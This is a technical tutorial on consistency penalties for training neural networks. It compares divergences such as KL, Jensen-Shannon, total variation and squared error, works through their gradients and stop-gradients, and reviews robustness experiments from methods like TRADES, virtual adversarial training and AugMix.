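# Consistency penalties: training a network to give the same prediction when its input is perturbed

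## What is a consistency penalty?

An optimiser trains a neural network on examples by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network, to reduce a training loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs match the known answers. A consistency penalty is an extra term in that loss. It measures how far the network's prediction on a slightly changed input is from its prediction on the original, so training favours networks whose predictions change little when the input changes slightly. Researchers use consistency penalties to train classifiers from few labelled examples, to make classifiers harder to fool, and to adapt language models to new tasks. The technique is also called consistency regularisation or consistency training. Regularisation is the general term for measures that stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely.

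An image classifier shows all the parts. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, so the network receives a list of 3,072 numbers, the input x. It computes ten raw scores from them, one per class, known as logits and written z₁ to z₁₀. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

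pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to 1. With only three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 would become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Here p(x) is the whole list of probabilities, and p(y | x) is the probability of class y. If y is the correct label, the usual training loss for that image is the cross-entropy, −log p(y | x). This loss is 0.41 when the correct class has probability 0.67 and 2.41 when it has probability 0.09.

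This loss only covers the training images, so a network can fit all of them and still behave erratically on images that are slightly different. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of two neighbouring video frames that look identical to a person. A leading classifier of the time put the probability of "fox" at 27% for one and 63% for the other.

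### The general form

A perturbation r is a list of changes, one for each entry of the clean input x, and x + r is the perturbed input. A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The l₂ norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The l∞ norm is the largest entry, ignoring sign. The perturbation set, or ε-ball, contains all perturbations whose norm is at most some radius ε.

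The l∞ and l₂ norms describe quite different sets of perturbations. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) uses an l∞ radius of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Every value can then shift by about eight of its 256 brightness levels at once, and the picture still looks the same. A perturbation that shifts every value by the full 0.031 has an l₂ length of about 1.7. An l₂ ball of that radius would also contain perturbations that concentrate the whole change in a handful of pixels and alter those pixels beyond recognition.

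The training objective with a consistency penalty is then

average of −log p(y | x) over labelled inputs + λ × average of D( p(x), p(x + r) ) over all inputs

D measures the difference between two lists of probabilities. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. D is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q). If the three-class network above gives logits of 2, 1, 0 on the clean input and 1, 2, 0 on the perturbed one, the two leading classes swap places and the KL divergence is 0.42. Both predictions come from the same network with the same weights, so the penalty requires at least one more pass through the network for each input.

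The number λ sets how much the penalty counts against the label loss. When λ is zero, training is ordinary. Papers write this weight in different ways. Zhang and colleagues divide by λ instead of multiplying, so their reported 1/λ = 6 is a weight of 6 in the notation used here. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) kept the weight at 1 throughout and tuned only ε, reasoning that the two settings have much the same effect for small radii.

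That leaves r. One option is to draw it at random, for instance by adding independent Gaussian noise to every pixel, as Zheng and colleagues did. The other is to search the perturbation set for the r that makes D largest, in which case the penalty becomes

max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of D( p(x), p(x + r) )

and each training step contains a small optimisation problem of its own, the inner maximisation. The choice matters more than one might expect, because images have so many dimensions. If the prediction is sensitive along one particular direction, a random perturbation of length ε will typically move a 3,072-entry input along that direction by only about ε/55. Random noise mostly misses the weak spot, and the worst-case search is there to find it.

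Some versions of the penalty are more general than the formula. Park, Kim and Kang (2021), in *Consistency Training with Virtual Adversarial Discrete Perturbation*, define the loss for a perturbed sample produced "by any transformation", which includes cropping or rotating an image and substituting words in a sentence. These changes fall outside any small norm ball around the input. Other methods perturb both copies, so neither prediction comes from an unperturbed input.

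### Two procedures that resemble it

Data augmentation also uses perturbed copies, but it adds them to the training set with the label of the original, so the loss on a copy is −log p(y | x + r). For example, a network might currently give a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.3 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat". Augmentation trains the network to raise the probability of "dog" on the perturbed copy. A consistency penalty trains it to match its prediction on the copy to its prediction on the original, 0.3 and 0.6, even though that prediction is wrong. When the network is trained with the penalty, only the label loss on the original photograph raises the probability of "dog".

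Zheng and colleagues use the second arrangement, with no label loss on the noisy copies, because they had found that adding one made their network fit its original task less well. Another advantage, according to Park and colleagues, is that a full list of probabilities carries more information than a label, which is 1 for one class and 0 for the rest. The two methods are similar enough in purpose that Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) could test one as a replacement for the other in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*.

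Adversarial training is the easier one to confuse with a worst-case penalty, since both search the perturbation set for trouble. It minimises

max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of −log p(y | x + r)

This procedure uses the true label both to search for r and to compute the loss that follows, while the consistency penalty uses it for neither. The difference vanishes when the network already gives the correct class a probability of 1 on the clean input, because KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + r) ) then equals −log p(y | x + r). The two procedures therefore do nearly the same thing on training images that the network has fitted well.

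Adversarial training and the consistency penalty differ where the network is unsure or wrong. Suppose it confidently classifies a picture of a dog as a cat. Adversarial training finds the perturbation that makes "dog" even less likely and trains the network to predict "dog" despite it. The consistency penalty uses the perturbation that changes the network's prediction most, which may well be one that turns "cat" into "dog", and trains the network to resist that change. The penalty therefore reinforces the mistake around a misclassified point, and the label loss has to correct the prediction at the point itself. Zhang and colleagues still consider it an advantage to keep the two terms separate, because the weight between them directly controls how much accuracy on clean inputs is traded for stability.

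Adversarial logit pairing, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, is a hybrid. It uses the true label to search for the perturbation r, and its loss includes a penalty on the distance between the outputs for the clean and the perturbed input.

### Training without labels

The penalty D( p(x), p(x + r) ) does not depend on the label y, so it can be computed for unlabelled images. This property first made the method popular. Labelling images takes human effort, while collecting them takes very little, and semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, needs a loss that works without labels. In one typical set-up from *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Laine and Aila, 2016), the network has labels for 4,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The label loss is averaged over those 4,000 images and the penalty over all 50,000.

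Miyato and colleagues call their version "virtual" adversarial training because it uses the network's current prediction as a virtual label. Ideally, the penalty would compare the perturbed prediction with the true distribution of labels for x, but that distribution is unknown for an unlabelled image. They argue that the substitution is reasonable when there are enough labelled examples to make the current prediction roughly right. It is riskier when there are very few.

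Training a network to agree with itself can help it learn the right answer. Miyato and colleagues illustrate this with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. Early in training, the decision boundary, the line where the predicted class changes, runs through clusters of points. Points near the boundary have large penalties because a small perturbation moves them across it. Training lowers the total penalty by moving the boundary into the empty space between clusters, and each cluster ends up with the class of the few labelled points inside it.

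The argument assumes that sparse regions separate the classes and that a perturbation never changes the true class. Where two classes overlap densely, a boundary in the empty space is in the wrong place. Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016), in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, rotated photographs of house numbers by up to 20 degrees, which does not change the digit. A rotation by 180 degrees turns a 6 into a 9, and a penalty on that pair would train the network to confuse them. Osada, Ahsan and colleagues (2020), in *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training*, use the term "local consistency" for the general premise that nearby inputs are likely to have the same output. The penalty does not check whether this premise holds at the chosen ε.

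### Where the idea came from

The idea predates deep learning. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding noise to a network's training inputs amounts to adding a smoothness penalty built from the first derivatives of its outputs. Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014), in *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*, added an explicit loss term for the disagreement between clean and noisy versions of a network, with noise on the internal units as well as the inputs. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, replaced random noise with the worst perturbation and named the resulting measure local distributional smoothness. Three variants with random perturbations followed in 2016. Zheng and colleagues targeted everyday distortions such as image compression, Sajjadi and colleagues compared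 four or five randomised passes of the same image, and Laine and Aila compared two, then replaced one of them with a running average of the network's past predictions. The 2017 paper on virtual adversarial training restated the worst-case penalty as a single objective over labelled and unlabelled data. Zhang and colleagues derived a penalty of the same form from a bound on the error rate under attack, and named their method TRADES. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, applied the worst-case penalty to fine-tuning pre-trained language models, where r perturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network.

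### The constant network

A network that returns the same ten probabilities for every image has a penalty of exactly zero, the lowest possible value, because its predictions on x and x + r always agree. This is true for any radius and any search procedure. The network is still useless, since on ten equally common classes it is right one time in ten.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the correct label flips from one strip of width ε to the next. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors on clean inputs, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so an attacker who can shift inputs by up to ε can make it wrong every time. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, so it is more accurate under attack. As the weight on the penalty grows without limit, the solution to their training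 objective approaches this constant classifier.

Training also starts close to this solution. Miyato and colleagues observed in 2015 that the penalty is nearly zero at first, because an untrained network gives almost uniform probabilities around every input. The label loss has to move the network away from this state. Laine and Aila therefore raise the penalty's weight slowly from zero over the first 80 passes through the data, and warn that with a faster rise the network easily gets stuck in a "degenerate solution" that classifies nothing. To avoid trivial solutions, Sajjadi and colleagues added a second label-free loss that favours predictions with one class near 1 and the others near 0. This excludes the uniform answer, but a network that predicts "cat" with full confidence for every photograph still has the lowest possible value on both label-free losses, and only its label loss is higher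 than a good network's.

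## Which divergence should measure the difference between two predictions?

The measures D used in consistency penalties differ in how heavily they penalise a given disagreement. In a two-class problem, squared error penalises a rise in one class's probability from 1% to 3% as much as a rise from 50% to 52%. The symmetrised KL divergence penalises the first rise 14 times as much as the second.

A network might predict P = (0.9, 0.1) on the clean input and Q = (0.6, 0.4) on the perturbed one. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is in units called nats.

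### KL in its two directions

The divergence with the clean prediction in first place is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

If the classes really occurred with probabilities P, a forecaster who announced Q would have an average cross-entropy 0.226 nats higher than one who announced P. Swapping the two predictions gives a different number:

KL(Q‖P) = 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) = −0.243 + 0.555 = 0.311

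The gap between the two directions widens as a probability approaches zero. Suppose the perturbed prediction were (0.999999, 0.000001) instead. KL(P‖Q) would be 1.06, because a class with a 10% chance on the clean input now has almost none, and each further tenfold drop in its perturbed probability would add another 0.23. KL(Q‖P) would be 0.105 and would barely change with further drops. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so both divergences are finite for finite logits, but neither has an upper bound.

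If the clean prediction comes first, the penalty is largest when a perturbation reduces a class's probability from a sizeable value to almost zero. TRADES (Zhang et al.) uses this order. In the reverse order, the penalty is largest when the perturbation gives probability to a class that had almost none.

### The symmetrised divergence and the logits

Adding the two directions removes the need to choose. The sum, which statisticians call the Jeffreys divergence, is

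J(P, Q) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P) = 0.538

Jiang and colleagues use this sum, without halving it, when they fine-tune language models for classification. For regression tasks, where the network returns a single number rather than a list of probabilities, they use the squared difference.

J has a simple form in terms of logits. Collecting the terms for each class gives

J = Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)(log pₖ − log qₖ)

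Let z be the logits on the clean input and z′ those on the perturbed one. The softmax formula gives log pₖ = zₖ − A, where A = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) is the normaliser, and likewise log qₖ = z′ₖ − A′. So

log pₖ − log qₖ = (zₖ − z′ₖ) − (A − A′)

The bracket (A − A′) is the same for every class. It therefore contributes (A − A′) Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ) to the sum, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. What remains is

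J = Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)(zₖ − z′ₖ)

Logits of (2.197, 0) and (0.405, 0) produce the two predictions in the running example. The second class has the same logit both times and drops out, and the first gives 0.3 × 1.792 = 0.538, as before. (One should not read much into the individual terms. Adding a constant to all the logits in z changes every term and leaves the total alone.)

The identity shows that J multiplies each change in probability by the change in logit, so J stays small when the logits change a lot but the probabilities barely change. If one class's logit goes from 10 to 20 while the other stays at 0, the network is practically certain both before and after, and J is 0.0005. A penalty on the squared difference of the logits, as in adversarial logit pairing, would be 100 for the same pair.

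When both factors are large, J is large. A perturbation that takes the first class from 0.99 to 0.01 changes the difference between the logits by 9.19, so J = 0.98 × 9.19 = 9.01. This one input adds as much to the average penalty as 17 inputs like the running example. Because the total probability that moves is at most 1, J can never exceed the gap between the largest and the smallest logit change, so it grows no faster than linearly in the logits.

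### Measures with an upper bound

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each prediction with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

In the running example, M is (0.75, 0.25), and the two KL divergences are 0.072 and 0.054, which average to 0.063. In every class, M is at least half as large as both P and Q, so no ratio inside the logarithms exceeds 2. A probability near zero therefore cannot make the measure arbitrarily large.

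If we toss a fair coin to choose between P and Q, then draw a class from the chosen prediction, JS is the average amount of information the class gives about the coin toss. The result of a fair coin toss contains log 2 = 0.693 nats of information, so JS cannot exceed this. The 0.99-against-0.01 pair has a JS of 0.637, or 92% of the maximum. If the network becomes more confident and the pair is 0.9999 against 0.0001, J doubles to 18.4 while JS rises only to 0.692.

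*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) applies the Jensen–Shannon divergence to three predictions, one for the original photograph and one for each of two altered copies. It makes each copy by blending several randomly chosen chains of operations such as rotation, then averages the KL divergences of the three predictions from their mean. The paper gives the logarithm of the number of classes as the upper bound, which is 2.30 for CIFAR-10. This bound is correct but loose. A class sampled from one of the three predictions gives at most enough information to identify which one it came from, so the divergence cannot exceed log 3 = 1.10 for any number of classes.

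Two other measures don't use logarithms. The total variation distance, TV = ½ Σ |p − q|, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two predictions assign to the same group of classes. Squared error is Σ (p − q)². In the running example, the total variation distance is 0.3 and the squared error is 0.18.

| Measure | Symmetric? | Upper bound | As one probability nears zero | Metric? | 0.9 vs 0.6 | 0.99 vs 0.01 |
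|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | no | none | grows without limit if q → 0 and p does not | no | 0.226 | 4.50 |
| KL(Q‖P) | no | none | grows without limit if p → 0 and q does not | no | 0.311 | 4.50 |
| J | yes | none | grows without limit if only one of the two → 0 | no | 0.538 | 9.01 |
| Jensen-Shannon | yes | log 2 = 0.693 | stays finite | no, but its square root is | 0.063 | 0.637 |
| Total variation | yes | 1 | nothing special | yes | 0.300 | 0.98 |
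| Squared error | yes | 2 | nothing special | no, but its square root is | 0.180 | 1.92 |

When two predictions are close, the logarithmic measures are nearly proportional to one another. KL in either direction is about half of J, and JS is about an eighth of J. For 0.62 against 0.60, J is 0.00168 and KL is 0.00084 both ways. Even in the running example, J/8 is 0.067, close to the true JS of 0.063. So for small disagreements, switching between KL, J and JS mostly just rescales the weight λ, and the choice among them only matters for inputs where the perturbation changes the prediction a lot. Squared error and total variation differ from these measures even for small changes, because they ignore how likely each class was to begin with.

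### Which of them are distances?

A metric is a distance that is symmetric, is zero only between identical objects, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Jiang and colleagues call their symmetrised KL, J, a metric, but it violates the triangle inequality. For example, take three two-class predictions that give the first class probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. J is 0.88 from 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.88 from 0.5 to 0.9, a total of 1.76, but it is 3.52 from 0.1 to 0.9.

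Taking the square root makes squared error satisfy the triangle inequality, but it doesn't always do so for J. √J satisfies the inequality for the triple above but not for 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, where the two steps are 0.46 and 0.94, a total of 1.40, and the direct distance is 1.50. For the same three predictions, the square root of JS gives steps of 0.15 and 0.32 and a direct distance of 0.44, so the inequality holds, and mathematicians have proved that it always does for √JS.

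A training run never uses the triangle inequality, so the failure does no harm there. It matters in proofs. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, object to adversarial training because it pulls the prediction at x + r towards the true label distribution at x. The true distribution may itself be slightly different at x + r, in which case training makes the network too smooth. They would rather compare the prediction at x + r with the true distribution at x + r, which nobody knows. With a metric D they can get round this:

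D(truth at x + r, prediction at x + r) ≤ D(truth at x + r, truth at x) + D(truth at x, prediction at x + r)

The first term on the right does not depend on the network, so reducing the second term lowers an upper bound on the quantity of interest. The same step is invalid for KL.

However, metrics performed poorly as training losses. Pang and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with eight different losses and three learning rates each, then attacked it with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for harmful perturbations by repeated gradient steps. At the best learning rate for each loss, squaring a metric raised accuracy under attack. Accuracy rose from 46.5% to 51.9% when the square root of JS was replaced by JS, from 47.8% to 52.0% when the l₁ distance (twice the total variation) was squared, and from 52.7% to 54.6% when the l₂ distance was squared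 to give the squared error. Squared error had the highest accuracy of the eight losses, and KL reached 53.0%. They attribute the metrics' lower accuracy to their slow growth, which puts too little emphasis on badly wrong predictions. They therefore extended their proof to convex increasing functions of a metric, which include both squared error and JS. These experiments used adversarial training, where the loss compares a prediction with a label, so they are only indirect evidence about a penalty that compares two predictions.

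### What a small divergence guarantees

Total variation is the easiest measure to interpret and J is among the most popular to train with. Pinsker's inequality connects them. In nats it reads

KL(P‖Q) ≥ 2 TV(P, Q)²

Pang and colleagues write the same inequality with the l₁ distance, as ½‖P − Q‖₁² ≤ KL(P‖Q). Total variation is symmetric, so the bound holds for KL(Q‖P) as well, and adding the two gives

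J(P, Q) ≥ 4 TV(P, Q)²

In the running example TV is 0.3, so J must be at least 0.36, and it is 0.538.

The inequality also gives an upper bound on TV when J is known. If J between the clean and the perturbed prediction is 0.01, TV is at most 0.05, so no class has gained or lost more than five percentage points. At worst, the leading class has lost five points and its nearest rival has gained five. A leading class that was more than ten points ahead is therefore still in front, and the network's answer has not changed. This guarantee covers only the perturbation for which J was measured, and extending it to the whole perturbation set requires the largest J within that set.

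J can be large even when TV is small. If a class's probability falls from 0.01 to one in a trillion, TV is 0.01, and nobody would notice the change in the classifier's behaviour. Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that J is at least 0.0004, but J is actually 0.23. A large J therefore doesn't prove that the predictions differ in a way that matters in practice.

Jensen-Shannon divergence also bounds total variation, with TV ≤ √(2 JS). *R2V Agent* (2026), a paper on teaching small language models when to ask for help, proves this by applying Pinsker's inequality on both sides of the midpoint. It then shows that an agent's expected loss over a task of H steps can differ between two perturbations of its inputs by at most H·L·√(2 × penalty), where L limits how fast the loss at one step changes with the prediction. The square root makes this bound rather weak, since the penalty has to fall to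 a quarter of its value to halve the bound. For a fixed penalty, the bound also grows in proportion to the length of the task.

Squared error fits into the same chain. The classes that gain probability gain TV in total, and the classes that lose it lose TV in total, so the squares on each side add up to at most TV². Hence

Σ (p − q)² ≤ 2 TV² ≤ KL(P‖Q)

Replacing KL with squared error while keeping λ fixed therefore always weakens the penalty, sometimes by a lot, so comparing the two requires care.

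### Do unlikely classes dominate when there are many?

ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10, has 1,000 classes. Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *THAT*, report that TRADES was unstable on ImageNet and failed to converge, and they cite another group that had the same problem. They attribute it to the formula for KL, which sums over every class. A typical prediction has a few large probabilities and nearly 1,000 tiny ones, so in their view most of the penalty comes from unlikely classes that play no part in the decision.

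When the clean prediction p is confident, unlikely classes tend to contribute little to its KL divergence from the perturbed prediction q, because each term p log(p/q) carries the factor p. Suppose p gives 0.9 to one class and 0.09 to another, while q gives them 0.6 and 0.38. The remaining 998 classes share 0.01 equally under p and 0.02 equally under q. Individual KL terms can be negative, so we compare contributions using p log(p/q) + q − p, which is never negative and has the same total. That total is 0.228, and the 998 unlikely classes together contribute 0.003, or a little over 1%.

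The number of classes doesn't matter here. If all 998 probabilities change by the same factor, their terms add up to exactly what a single class with probability 0.01 would contribute. Uneven changes make the tail contribute more, but they have to be very large to make much difference. If half of the unlikely classes become ten times as likely and the other half become a tenth as likely, with the second class's probability adjusting to keep the total at 1, the tail's share of the divergence rises to about 17%.

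A small q in the denominator does not by itself make the loss most sensitive to unlikely classes, although Wu and colleagues also argue that it does. The derivative of KL with respect to q is −p/q, which is very large in magnitude when q is far below p but equals −1 for every class when the two predictions agree. Training adjusts logits rather than probabilities, and the derivative with respect to a logit on the perturbed input is q − p, which is tiny for a class that is unlikely in both predictions.

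Their claim can be true when the network is unsure. If the leading class has probability 0.4 in both predictions and the perturbation only reshuffles the remaining 0.6 among the other classes, the whole divergence comes from those classes. Such cases were probably common in their experiments, where an ordinary adversarially trained 50-layer network classified only 50.8% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. But classes that together hold 60% of the probability are hardly negligible, and a consistency penalty arguably should count them. The instability that Wu and colleagues saw may well be real, but small probabilities alone don't convincingly explain it.

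Squared error has the opposite problem with many classes, because it can be small even when two predictions disagree completely. If one prediction spreads its probability evenly over the first 500 of 1,000 classes and another spreads it evenly over the other 500, TV and JS are at their maximums of 1 and log 2, and KL is infinite. Squared error is 1,000 × 0.002² = 0.004, about the same as between predictions of 0.55 and 0.50 in a two-class problem. This is a practical weakness for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of possible next words and often spread their probability widely.

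### Experiments that swap the divergence

*Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) comes closest to a controlled comparison of divergences. Its method makes two randomly augmented copies of each image, attacks both, and penalises the difference between the resulting predictions. The default measure of that difference is JS, and one experiment changes only the measure. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images, under PGD, and under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks.

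| Measure in the added penalty | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 82.70 | 53.58 | 43.25 |
| Squared error | 83.05 | 54.32 | 47.30 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 83.63 | 55.00 | 47.68 |

JS is best in every column, but it beats squared error by less than one point. KL is four points behind under AutoAttack. Repeated runs of a closely related set-up in the same paper had standard deviations below 0.3 points, so KL's deficit is too large to be chance. KL also drops ten points from PGD to AutoAttack, while the others drop seven, which suggests that some of its apparent resistance came from PGD, the weaker attack, failing to find perturbations that exist.

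Part of the gap in results may come from the strength of the penalty rather than the shape of the divergence, because KL is about four times as large as JS for similar predictions and so applies a much stronger penalty at an equal λ. The base method also appears to be TRADES, whose own KL term between clean and attacked inputs stayed in place throughout, so the experiment tested a second penalty added to that one.

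Pang and colleagues replaced KL with squared error in TRADES itself, in both the label term and the consistency penalty. With KL, TRADES reached 81.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 49.1% under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs. With squared error, it reached 83.5% and 49.4%. The two-point gain on clean images is far larger than the variation between runs, but the gain under attack is within it. They also halved the learning rate for the squared-error version and used a different criterion to choose the best stage of training. The result favours squared error combined with these other changes, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing the penalty.

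In their larger experiments, which used squared error throughout and a million artificially generated training images, they lowered the weight on the penalty from 6 to 3. Clean accuracy rose from 86.6% to 88.6%, and accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at about 61%. The gain on clean images was as large as the gain from changing the divergence in the smaller network, so a comparison of divergences at a single weight partly reflects the choice of weight.

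Results from another method also hint that the exact form of the penalty is secondary. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) penalises the difference between the losses on an original and an altered image instead of the difference between the two lists of probabilities. In the same set-up as the JS method above, this method scored 86.2% on clean images and 56.7% under PGD, against 86.5% and 56.5% for JS.

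Readers often first encounter the JS penalty in AugMix, but the paper offers no evidence that JS works better than other divergences. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding the penalty reduced the error rate on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 13.1% to 11.2%. They also found that comparing the original image with two altered copies worked better than comparing it with one. Neither experiment replaced JS with KL or squared error.

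More recent work has not settled on one measure. *D2R* (2025) trains a network to match the predictions of a separate guide network, and reports that squared error plus KL gives better robustness than squared error alone. It argues that KL responds to subtle changes in probability that squared error misses, which agrees with the arithmetic for unlikely classes. But adding a second term also increases the total penalty for disagreement, so the comparison again changes the penalty's strength as well as its shape. *RegMix* (2025) also starts from adversarial training methods that rely on squared error, and argues for adding constraints on the probability distributions. Pang and colleagues had recommended a replacement in the opposite direction three years earlier.

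*Robust Alignment* (2026) uses JS for its consistency term, describing it as a symmetrised and smoothed variant of KL and citing the 2021 consistency method as the reason. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) has a more specific need for symmetry, because it trains a language model to give the same answer to several phrasings of a question, none of which is the clean one. Its penalty is therefore the average JS over every pair of phrasings. A one-directional KL would require choosing arbitrarily which phrasing comes first in each pair. J is also symmetric, but a single pair with confident and opposite answers could outweigh many others in the average, while JS is at most 0.693 for any pair.

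## Does it matter which of the two predictions is held fixed?

Training can make two different predictions agree by changing either one. Suppose the network predicts P = (0.9, 0.1) on the clean input and Q = (0.6, 0.4) on the perturbed one. Training can raise the 0.6 to 0.9, which keeps the network confident when the input changes, or lower the 0.9 to 0.6, which makes it less confident on the clean input. Either change brings any measure of divergence between the two predictions to zero.

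The gradient of the penalty with respect to the logits determines how much each prediction moves. Each entry is the rate at which the penalty grows as one logit grows, and training pushes that logit in the direction that lowers the penalty. A stop-gradient treats one prediction as a constant, so that only the other is pushed. Holding the clean prediction fixed in this way changes the weight update but does not affect the search for the worst perturbation r, because the clean prediction does not depend on r.

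### The push on each side

Let z be the clean logits and z′ the perturbed ones. KL(P‖Q) is Σ p log p − Σ p log q, and only the last sum depends on z′. Raising z′ₖ changes log qₖ at the rate 1 − qₖ and every other log q at the rate −qₖ. Since the entries of P add up to 1, the total is

∂KL(P‖Q)/∂z′ₖ = qₖ − pₖ

On the clean side, raising zₖ changes pₖ at the rate pₖ(1 − pₖ) and every other pⱼ at the rate −pₖpⱼ. The probabilities also appear inside the logarithm, but those contributions cancel because the probabilities always sum to 1. What remains is

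∂KL(P‖Q)/∂zₖ = pₖ ( log(pₖ/qₖ) − KL(P‖Q) )

In the running example, the gradient for the first perturbed logit is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.300, so training raises that logit. The gradient for the first clean logit is 0.9 × (0.405 − 0.226) = +0.161, so training lowers it. The gradients for the second class have the same magnitudes but opposite signs.

KL(Q‖P) has the same gradients with the roles exchanged. Adding the two directions gives those of the symmetrised divergence J:

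∂J/∂z′ₖ = (qₖ − pₖ) + qₖ ( log(qₖ/pₖ) − KL(Q‖P) )

∂J/∂zₖ = (pₖ − qₖ) + pₖ ( log(pₖ/qₖ) − KL(P‖Q) )

The table gives the gradients for the first logit in the running example and in a second case where the clean prediction is 0.999 instead of 0.9.

| Penalty | 0.9 vs 0.6: perturbed | 0.9 vs 0.6: clean | 0.999 vs 0.6: perturbed | 0.999 vs 0.6: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q), clean prediction frozen | −0.300 | 0 | −0.399 | 0 |
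| KL(P‖Q) | −0.300 | +0.161 | −0.399 | +0.006 |
| KL(Q‖P) | −0.430 | +0.300 | −1.560 | +0.399 |
| J | −0.730 | +0.461 | −1.959 | +0.405 |

When the clean prediction is nearly certain, KL(P‖Q) has almost no gradient on the clean side, so a stop-gradient there would change almost nothing. With two classes, this gradient is p(1 − p) times the change in the gap between the logits, and p(1 − p) is only about 0.001 at p = 0.999. The clean-side gradients of KL(Q‖P) and J don't shrink in this way because they contain the plain difference p − q, which is largest when a confident prediction falls sharply under perturbation.

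None of this matters much when the disagreement is small. With predictions of 0.62 on the clean input and 0.60 on the perturbed one, KL(P‖Q) gives gradients of −0.0200 and +0.0198, so both predictions move by almost the same amount, as they do for J. Freezing the clean prediction then removes one of two nearly equal gradients.

### Confidence on clean inputs

The label loss pushes the clean prediction the other way. If the first class is correct, the gradient of −log p with respect to its logit is p − 1, or −0.100 in the running example. KL(P‖Q) with a weight of 1 adds +0.161, so the two together lower the network's confidence in a correct answer. At a weight of 6, which TRADES often uses, the penalty adds +0.97.

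Suppose the network cannot get the perturbed prediction above 0.6, perhaps because the perturbation hides most of the evidence. The label loss and KL(P‖Q) then balance when the clean prediction is about 0.83 at a weight of 1, and about 0.66 at a weight of 6. If J replaces KL(P‖Q) at a weight of 1, the balance point is about 0.74. If the penalty treats the clean prediction as fixed, there is no balance point, and the label loss keeps pushing that prediction towards 1. The perturbed prediction usually improves during training, so these figures exaggerate the loss of confidence.

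Some loss of confidence may be appropriate. If a slight change to a photograph really makes its class doubtful, a prediction of 0.99 on the original is arguably too high. But the penalty lowers confidence wherever the network is currently unstable, whether or not the photograph is ambiguous.

The clean prediction still changes under a stop-gradient, because the same weights produce both predictions. Consider the bias of the first class, a number that the last layer adds to that class's logit for every input. Its gradient is the sum of the gradients through the two predictions. For KL(P‖Q) with both predictions free, that is −0.300 + 0.161 = −0.139. With a stop-gradient on the clean prediction, it is −0.300, so the bias rises more than twice as fast, which also raises the clean prediction for that class.

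The stop-gradient can reverse the direction of the update. If the clean prediction is 0.6 and the perturbed one 0.9, the gradient of KL(P‖Q) for the shared bias is +0.300 from the perturbed side and −0.430 from the clean side, a total of −0.130. Ordinary training would therefore raise the bias, but training with a frozen clean prediction uses only the +0.300 and lowers it. Lowering the bias by 0.1 increases the divergence from 0.311 to 0.324, so a training step with a stop-gradient can increase the reported penalty.

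### What the main methods do

Virtual adversarial training holds the clean prediction fixed. Miyato and colleagues (2015) simplified the gradient in two steps. The worst perturbation r depends on the weights, so the exact gradient includes a term for how r changes with them. They found this term so volatile that the penalty did not regularise effectively when they included it. Ignoring it gave better generalisation and a smoother model. They then replaced the clean prediction with a constant computed from the current weights, and reported "even better generalization performance".

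That report is the most direct evidence for freezing, but Miyato and colleagues give no figures with it, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Freezing also saves computation, because the clean prediction for an unlabelled image then needs only a forward pass, with no backward pass to compute its gradient.

Zhang and colleagues write the TRADES update as the gradient of the whole loss with respect to the weights. Both predictions depend on those weights, so neither is held fixed. Zhang and colleagues also mention that the two predictions can be swapped in the penalty. The table above suggests that swapping them has a large effect for confident images, since the push on a clean prediction of 0.999 rises from 0.006 to 0.399.

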